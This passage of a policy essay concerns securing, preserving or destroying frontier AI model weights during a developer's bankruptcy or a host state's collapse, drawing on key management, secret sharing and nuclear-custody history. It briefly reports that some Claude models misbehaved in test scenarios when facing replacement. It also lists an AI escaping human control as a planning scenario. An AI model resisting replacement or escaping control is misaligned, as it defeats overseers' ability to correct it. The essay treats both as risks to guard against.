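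Staff leaving a threatened data centre may not destroy the weights by smashing the drives. The draft warns that bending, cutting or shooting a drive can leave parts that a laboratory could read. It recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot of data. Magnets don't reliably erase flash drives.

A cloud customer usually cannot physically access the drives, so destroying the encryption key may be the only workable option. The final guidance still includes advice on destroying keys, but for most other techniques it refers readers to outside standards such as IEEE 2883.

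### Destroying the key instead of the file

Making encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key is called cryptographic erasure. A developer could do it as follows:

1. Encrypt the weights before saving them to any drive.
2. Encrypt that key with a second one, the "wrapping key", and store the wrapping key in a separate security module.
3. Record where every copy of both keys is.
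4. When it is time to erase, shut down the machines running the model.
5. Destroy every copy of the wrapping key, and any copy of the first key that someone saved without wrapping it.
6. Try to decrypt a stored file, and confirm that this fails.

Destroying the encryption keys, the fifth step, can take a fraction of a second if the list of keys is correct, while overwriting a petabyte of checkpoints at one gigabyte per second would take one machine more than 11 days. Anyone who later found the encrypted files would have to guess the key, which is hopeless with a 256-bit key and sound encryption.

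Cryptographic erasure does not affect unencrypted copies, such as a file on an engineer's laptop. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it for a drive if someone saved, or may have saved, sensitive data there before turning on encryption, because traces of the unencrypted data may remain.

A careful company backs up its keys so that one broken machine can't make its model unreadable, but each backup is another copy to find and destroy. The cloud company's rules may also delay destruction. Amazon's key service makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes an ordinary key, which protects them from mistakes but is far too slow for a coup. A customer who supplied the key material can delete it from the service at once, but this makes the weights permanently unreadable only if no other copy of the key material exists.

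Running machines hold decrypted weights or keys in memory. Memory chips can keep their contents briefly after losing power, especially when cold, so an attacker may be able to read those contents by restarting the machine or moving the chips to another one. These "cold-boot" attacks are well documented on consumer hardware, according to *Tessera* (2026), a design for protecting models on small devices. They are harder on data-centre AI chips, whose main memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. Staff should still shut the machines down early and guard them for a while afterwards.

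### Splitting a key among five people

A single keyholder can lose the key, sell it or disappear. The developer could instead split the key into five shares so that any three, but no fewer, are enough to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979, based on the fact that three points determine a parabola.

Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes:

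- f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

The five shares are the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. At x = 0 the formula gives the secret. The holders of the first three shares can calculate it without knowing the formula:

- 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime. Two shares then fit every possible secret equally well, so they reveal nothing about the real one.

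Suppose that each custodian has a 10 percent chance of being compromised and a 20 percent chance of being unreachable when needed, independently of the others. The number of shares required changes the risks:

| Shares needed | Chance that an attacker gets the key | Chance that the owner can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 74% |
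| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

For three of five, the chance of exposure is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five custodians are compromised:

- 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

A lone custodian would expose the key 10 percent of the time and be available 80 percent of the time, so requiring three of five custodians lowers the risk of exposure and raises the chance that the key is available.

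Custodians' failures are not independent in a collapse, because one event affects several of them at once. If all five work for the same company, they may lose their jobs on the same day, and soldiers could detain them in one evening if they live in the same capital. If a collapse gave each custodian a 50 percent chance of being compromised and a 60 percent chance of being unreachable, an attacker would get the key half the time, and the owner could use it only 32 percent of the time.

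The custodians should therefore have different employers, live in different places and depend on different funders. A developer might choose its own security chief, a trust company, a law firm, a government laboratory and an organisation in an allied country. The custodians also need a safe way to combine their shares, preferably inside a security module, because anyone who assembles the key on an ordinary computer then holds the whole key.

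If the key has been split and no complete copy exists, any three custodians can make the weights permanently unreadable by destroying their shares, because the two remaining shares are too few to rebuild the key. This is useful in an emergency, but three frightened or bribed custodians could also destroy a very valuable asset.

### Keys that expire

A developer may lose its connection to a site before it can send a command, for example if the host state's internet fails, so it needs a lock set up beforehand. It can give each server permission to use the decryption key for, say, 24 hours at a time. If a server doesn't receive a renewal, it wipes the key and the decrypted weights from its memory.

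A key is only a number, so it doesn't expire by itself. The hardware storing it has to erase it at a set time, using a clock that the people holding the hardware can't turn back. Any copy of the key extracted earlier would still work after that.

Accidental lockouts are the main everyday danger. If one daily renewal in a thousand fails and the system doesn't try again, the chance of at least one lockout in a year is:

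- 1 − 0.999^365 = 31 percent

Retrying failed renewals over several hours would prevent most accidental lockouts. A lockout is fairly harmless if the developer has another copy of the key and can send it again. Letting the only copy expire this way would be reckless, because an unpaid bill for the renewal service could then permanently destroy the model.

Shorter permissions give captors less time to use the model but make accidents more likely. A 24-hour permission could leave them with a working model for most of a day. A one-hour permission might suit a site near a war, while sites at home could use longer ones.

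Expiring keys may also put people in danger. Armed men who learn when the model will lock have a reason to threaten the engineers before then. It would help if nobody on site could renew the key and this were widely known. Captors could still threaten local staff to pressure colleagues abroad, so the company should decide in advance who may refuse to renew the key, and should get its staff out before relying on a lock. An insider could also extort the company by threatening to block renewals.

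### Why deletion is hard to prove

Suppose a developer has 200 copies of a model and destroys each one with 99 percent reliability. The chance that all of them are gone is:

- 0.99^200 = 13 percent

On average, two copies would survive. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 200, the developer could fail only about once in 1,900 attempts. Cryptographic erasure improves the odds by reducing the number of things to destroy. If the 200 copies are all encrypted with one key, and five copies of that key exist, the same 99 percent reliability gives:

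- 0.99^5 = 95 percent

Both calculations assume a complete inventory. A custodian can film a drive melting without showing that it was the only drive.

Cryptographic erasure is particularly hard to check afterwards, because the encrypted file looks the same as before. The NIST draft says that assurance has to come from checking how the organisation encrypted the data and handled the keys. A security module can sign a record that it destroyed its key, which is good evidence that the module's own copy is gone but doesn't rule out a backup of the key stored elsewhere, such as in a safe.

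The draft includes a sample certificate for recording what an organisation sanitised and how. For frontier weights, a judge should ask for more than this certificate or a sworn statement like the one regulators accepted from Everalbum. Useful evidence would include the key inventory, access logs going back to training, and a witness who doesn't work for the seller.

### Reasons to keep a copy

Destroying the weights is the only choice that can't be reversed, and several groups could have good reasons to object, such as creditors counting on the money from a sale. If managers erase a valuable model just before filing for bankruptcy, a trustee might sue them for wasting the company's property. After the filing, they would generally need the court's permission to erase it.

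A court may also need the model as evidence. Someone who blames a chatbot for a death might want experts to test the version the victim used, since a later one could behave differently. US companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a bankruptcy case or federal investigation is a crime.

Researchers learn from old models too, for example by testing whether a newly discovered kind of deception was already present in earlier versions. Users may depend on a model in their work or prefer it to its replacement. Keeping the weights helps these users only if someone pays to run the model.

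The developer could usually meet most of these needs by keeping one encrypted copy offline, splitting its key, and destroying all other copies. The creditors could still sell the model, and a judge could still have experts test it. If each custodian's 10 percent risk applied every year and the shares never changed, an attacker would have about a 77 percent chance of collecting three within ten years. The custodians should replace the shares every year and destroy the old ones, so that shares stolen in different years don't work together. That would cut the ten-year risk to about 8 percent. A late leak would also do much less harm than one in the first few months, because by then anyone could probably download a stronger model.

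Some models should still be destroyed completely. If no trustworthy custodian will take an unusually dangerous model, erasing it is safer than leaving it with a company that is running out of money. A model trained on children's private chats is a harder case, since even a well-guarded copy still contains whatever the model memorised about the children.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

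In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The November wording therefore requires nothing after the company is gone.

The company addressed that case in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. The document says Anthropic will also "try to find a way to preserve these weights" if it ceases to exist, with exceptions for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them. This goes further than the November promise, but it is a statement of intent, and the constitution names no custodian or source of funding.

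Bankruptcy would also make it unclear when Anthropic's promise ends. A company in Chapter 11 still exists, so the promise would continue, though a judge might let the managers sell the weights to a buyer that had made no such promise. In Chapter 7, the legal entity can exist for years with no staff, and the trustee's main duty would be to the creditors. A public promise is probably too weak to be binding in either case. Anthropic could make it much stronger by putting money in a trust now and signing a contract with a custodian.

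Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving weights. The first two are that it supports research and serves users who value particular models. The third is safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. The fourth, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on digital minds, welcomes the precedent but argues that preservation does less for a model's welfare than it may seem to.

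Preserving a model is much cheaper than offering it to the public. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without committing to do the same for every model. The cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, while storing a retired model requires only a few drives and someone to guard them.

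The promise is compatible with good security because it doesn't require a particular number of copies. Anthropic could honour it by keeping one well-protected copy of each model, plus a spare in case the drive fails, and erasing the rest.

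## What the nuclear record can and cannot teach about weights

Deleting an encryption key can destroy a spare copy of a model in a fraction of a second, while removing the uranium from Ulba took three cargo planes and a team of 31. But anyone dealing with a failed owner faces much the same practical questions about weights as about uranium.

| Case | Who held it | Inventory | Who had authority | Time to act | Who paid | Could anyone check the result? |
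|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia caesium, 1985–87 | Nobody, after the clinic left | Licence on file, but out of date | Brazil's regulator, which did not know | Nearly two years | Nobody, before the accident | Mostly, with radiation meters |
| Moab tailings, from 1998 | Bankrupt mill owner | Yes | NRC, then Energy Department | Years | Mainly US taxpayers | Yes |
| Ulba uranium, 1993–94 | State-controlled plant | On paper | Kazakhstan | Over a year | United States | Yes, by measuring it |
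| Sukhumi uranium, from 1993 | Institute in separatist territory | Yes, from 1992 | Georgia in law, separatists in practice | Little or none once war began | Nobody | Only that some was missing |
| Russian sites, 1993–2014 | Russia | Poor at first | Russia | About 20 years | United States and Russia | Only where Russia allowed it |
| Character.AI models, 2026 | Developer in Chapter 11 | No public list of copies | Bankruptcy court | 80 days planned | The company | Not for stray copies |
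| Claude export order, 2026 | Anthropic and its hosts | Order did not require one | Commerce Department | About 90 minutes | Anthropic | Access yes, copies no |
| Gulf data centres, 2026 | AWS and its customers | No public list | Host states and AWS | About a day | Mainly AWS and its customers | Not for weights |

The eight cases are too few and too different to support statistics, but the two bottom rows show how little time an AI emergency may allow. Kazakhstan and the United States could negotiate for a year because the uranium stayed in its warehouse. A team sent to secure model weights would have to do most of its negotiating before anything went wrong.

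The table also suggests that money helps only when someone in control of the site will cooperate. American funds helped at Ulba but not at Sukhumi.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between uranium and model weights is that weights can be copied. Once the Americans had Ulba's uranium, nobody else had it. Moving a model to a vault achieves little if another copy remains, so a team has to judge its success by who else can still run the model. Copying also makes failure harder to repair. When Georgia caught a smuggler with 100 grams of uranium, it took those 100 grams off the market, but police who catch someone selling weights can't know how many buyers already have them.

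Weights also give off no radiation. A borrowed radiation meter revealed the caesium in Goiânia, but no airport detector can distinguish a drive containing a frontier model from one containing ordinary files. The difference is smaller for bomb material, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a smuggler can shield it.

Most of the nuclear material belonged to governments, so one president could agree to give it up. In a developer's bankruptcy, the managers need a judge's approval to hand over the weights, and lenders and licensees can object.

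Weights can also be worth far more than the nuclear material was. The United States offered about $10 million for Ulba's uranium, roughly 5 percent of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra. A high price gives creditors a reason to pay for guards until the sale, but also a reason to sell to the highest bidder even when another buyer would be safer.

The last difference helps defenders. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so somebody has to guard it indefinitely, while a model's lead over its rivals lasts months.

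### Where it holds

Nuclear custody and the custody of model weights both depend on people who expect to be paid. AI staff may leave even faster than Soviet nuclear workers did, because they have better job offers. Character.AI had lost three-quarters of its employees to Disney by the day after it filed for bankruptcy.

Outsiders also have to negotiate access, whether to a uranium store or to a cloud company's servers. Weights have a large advantage because a developer that controls the keys from abroad can lock a model without entering the building. The Americans had no similar way to secure uranium.

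A vault for model weights still needs upkeep after the emergency ends, though not for as long as uranium storage does. It needs software updates, replacements for keyholders who leave, and defences against AI models that can hack and were developed after it opened.

Money has to be available in advance, but money alone isn't enough. Cooperative Threat Reduction started slowly because the Pentagon had to negotiate agreements before it could spend much. An AI programme should therefore sign its contracts in advance too.

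### The scholarly debate

Political scientists have argued for years about whether AI policy should borrow from nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear policy. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. They also point out that governments disagree about AI's dangers, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons.

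Some defenders of the nuclear comparison focus on hardware. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. This weakens the comparison especially when a developer collapses, because the developer has already finished the training that chip controls are meant to prevent.

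Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence and for examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The argument is partly persuasive, but Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so the sample probably overrepresents people who already found the analogy useful.

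Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study, which Hatz summarises, is more directly relevant to a rescue programme. Ding examined when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. The complexity of the technology made a large difference. Engineers can explain a simple device without revealing much about their weapons. Transferring a complex one requires much more trust, because engineers from both sides have to work closely together and each side risks exposing secrets.

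The American experience in Russia fits Ding's theory fairly well. Russia accepted fences and bar codes at many sites but kept Americans out of the plants that assembled its warheads. But the secrecy of those plants might explain the refusal on its own.

Ding applies the idea to "permissive action links for AI", named after the coded locks that stop unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. Applied to weights, the theory suggests that a host state would readily accept advice on encryption and splitting keys. The state would be warier of an American device that could lock models inside its data centres, and might want to inspect the design for a hidden way to shut down everything else there. The United States might refuse to share the design, for fear of helping attackers.

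The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage finds reason for optimism in the Soviet collapse. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he says that large investments in security have kept nuclear weapons from thieves, and that countries have helped each other because almost nobody benefits from loose ones. One objection is that weapons sit idle while models are in constant use. He replies that a deterrent also has to be ready at any moment, and that companies protect valuable encryption keys that the whole internet relies on.

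Brundage is probably right that a determined developer could protect its weights much better than most do now. But the plan includes guards, repeated security tests and several people to approve each transfer, and a bankrupt company may have none of these. The argument is therefore a better reason to prepare for a collapse than to be relaxed about one.

Biological weapons may be a better comparison for copying, since someone with a small sample of a germ can grow more. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compared five international security agreements, found that a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, until defectors exposed it. A programme for securing weights should therefore reward employees who report hidden copies, because inspectors alone are unlikely to find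 them.

### Is it pointless if open models soon catch up?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western security agencies that governments can no longer keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, there may be little point in guarding a bankrupt developer's model when criminals can download a similar one.

How strong this objection is depends on which ability one measures. The table below uses Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

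| Ability | Open models tested | Gap behind closed models | Source, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December |
| General | Leading models since January | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October |

A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in hacking. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's general measure. In a joint British and American cyber test, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot then deliberately reduced its next model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1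 Pro*).

Other open developers have been less cautious. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. The model came out about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model they knew of with this ability. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but their finding is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

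Those five months were useful. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Some of these may not have been fixed, and Anthropic has an interest in defending its restricted release, but this is still the best evidence that a delay of a few months can help defenders.

How much delay is left depends on the model's age. Suppose that a developer files for bankruptcy 60 days after releasing a leading model, and that the current gaps hold:

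- General ability: 93 − 60 = 33 days
- Cyber ability, at six months: 183 − 60 = 123 days

Character.AI planned to close its sale in 80 days. On that schedule, open models would match the bankrupt developer's model in general ability well before the sale closed, but would not match it in hacking until about six weeks afterward. An unreleased model could keep its lead longer.

Biology is harder to judge because there seems to be no comparable measurement of the gap. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test in which an expert graded answers to a question about breaking open human cells in patient samples. Two open models scored 85 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 75 percent. The test used one harmless question and one grader, so it is very weak evidence about weapons.

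AI progress in biology seems to have been uneven. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable but not distinctly better than earlier ones, which might give open models time to catch up. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that mid-2025 models often gave novices wrong laboratory advice, and that newer models were more accurate. If a year makes that much difference, a gap of several months could matter too.

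A few months may also give less protection in biology, because developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. But an epidemic could kill many people, so even a short delay might be worth the expense. Until someone measures the gap, it would be prudent to guard a model with unusually strong biological abilities.

The objection is therefore right about older models but too sweeping about the newest ones. A programme should stop guarding a model once open models match its dangerous abilities, unless the guarded model contains private data. Open models also make captured chips more important, because an armed group that seizes a data centre can run a downloaded model even if the developer has locked its own.

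### What a standing programme would need

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, propose several of the parts a rescue programme would need. They want the US government to have an AI emergency unit, written plans with clear triggers, regular drills and a defined role for each agency. They also note that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. Their three scenarios are an AI system escaping human control, a foreign theft of weights, and someone using a public model to make biological weapons. None begins with a bankruptcy or a collapsing host state, so a rescue programme would have to add those scenarios.

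Securing weights in a collapse would need a law that put one agency in charge. The agency should be able to keep a confidential register of custodians, order them to preserve or lock a covered model, and send in a team if they can't comply. It should need strong evidence that security is failing before it issues an order, and a judge should review the order within days. Without these limits, a government could use the power to punish a company it disliked, as some critics suspected in the case of Anthropic. The law would also have to say how to compensate creditors if the agency blocked a sale.

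The emergency team could be small, but it would need cloud engineers, encryption-key specialists, bankruptcy lawyers and diplomats who had worked together before. Drills could test how well the team finds copies. For example, an auditor might hide 20 harmless marked files among a developer's backups and ask the team to find them. Finding 17 of them, or 85 percent, would be more informative than a certificate that the team had searched. Real stolen copies would be harder to find than planted files.

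Prepaid custody means a custodian has already signed a contract and has the money to start work the day a developer stops paying. Developers should fund this themselves, through trusts that their creditors cannot claim, as part of the wind-down plans discussed earlier. If taxpayers paid, developers would have less reason to prepare for their own failure. The government might still need a reserve for a model whose owner had not contributed enough.

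The programme would also need at least two receiving sites, preferably in different stable countries. Each could store encrypted models while other organisations held shares of the keys. A vault holding several failed developers' models would be an attractive target, and rival governments might suspect the host of using them. Separating the files from the keys would reduce both problems, and the programme should move only models worth keeping.

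Agreements with host states should settle who may lock the weights, remove drives and disable chips, and who protects the staff doing it. They should be negotiated before the chips arrive, while the host still wants something. At Mayak, the Americans lost most of their leverage once the storage building was nearly finished, so chip exporters would do better to deliver in stages. The host could receive something in return, such as cheaper access to models. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues found that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies both offer members help with peaceful technology.

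An agreement can still fail if the host changes its mind. Russia stopped allowing inspections under the New START arms treaty in 2022, and a new government might do the same under an AI agreement. The developer therefore needs a lock that works without the host's continuing consent, but a host may refuse to accept one. A compromise would limit the lock to the developer's own weights and let the host's engineers confirm that it can't affect other customers.

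### Which costs would remain

Much of what the United States paid for in the former Soviet Union has no equivalent for weights. Securing them would not require blowing up missile silos, building a plant to process rocket fuel or flying tonnes of metal across the world. An encrypted model fits on a few drives and would need guarding for perhaps two years. If the programme also tried to recover chips, it would still need trucks and warehouses.

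The programme would still have to pay for people and negotiation. It would need to pay its team between emergencies, keep the developer's staff in their jobs, maintain the sites, and hire auditors independent of both the team and the staff. Engineers' wages would be far higher than the roughly $20 a day that the science centres paid Soviet weapons specialists. Searching for copies would be a largely new expense, and if a government blocked the sale of a valuable model, compensation could exceed all the other costs.

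Money could also go to the wrong places, as it did in Russia, where the Americans made the most progress at the sites that let them in. Cautious developers would probably join an AI programme first, though they might need the least help securing their weights. The programme should therefore report what share of all the most dangerous models it could lock today, including models from developers that refuse to join, rather than how many agreements it has signed.
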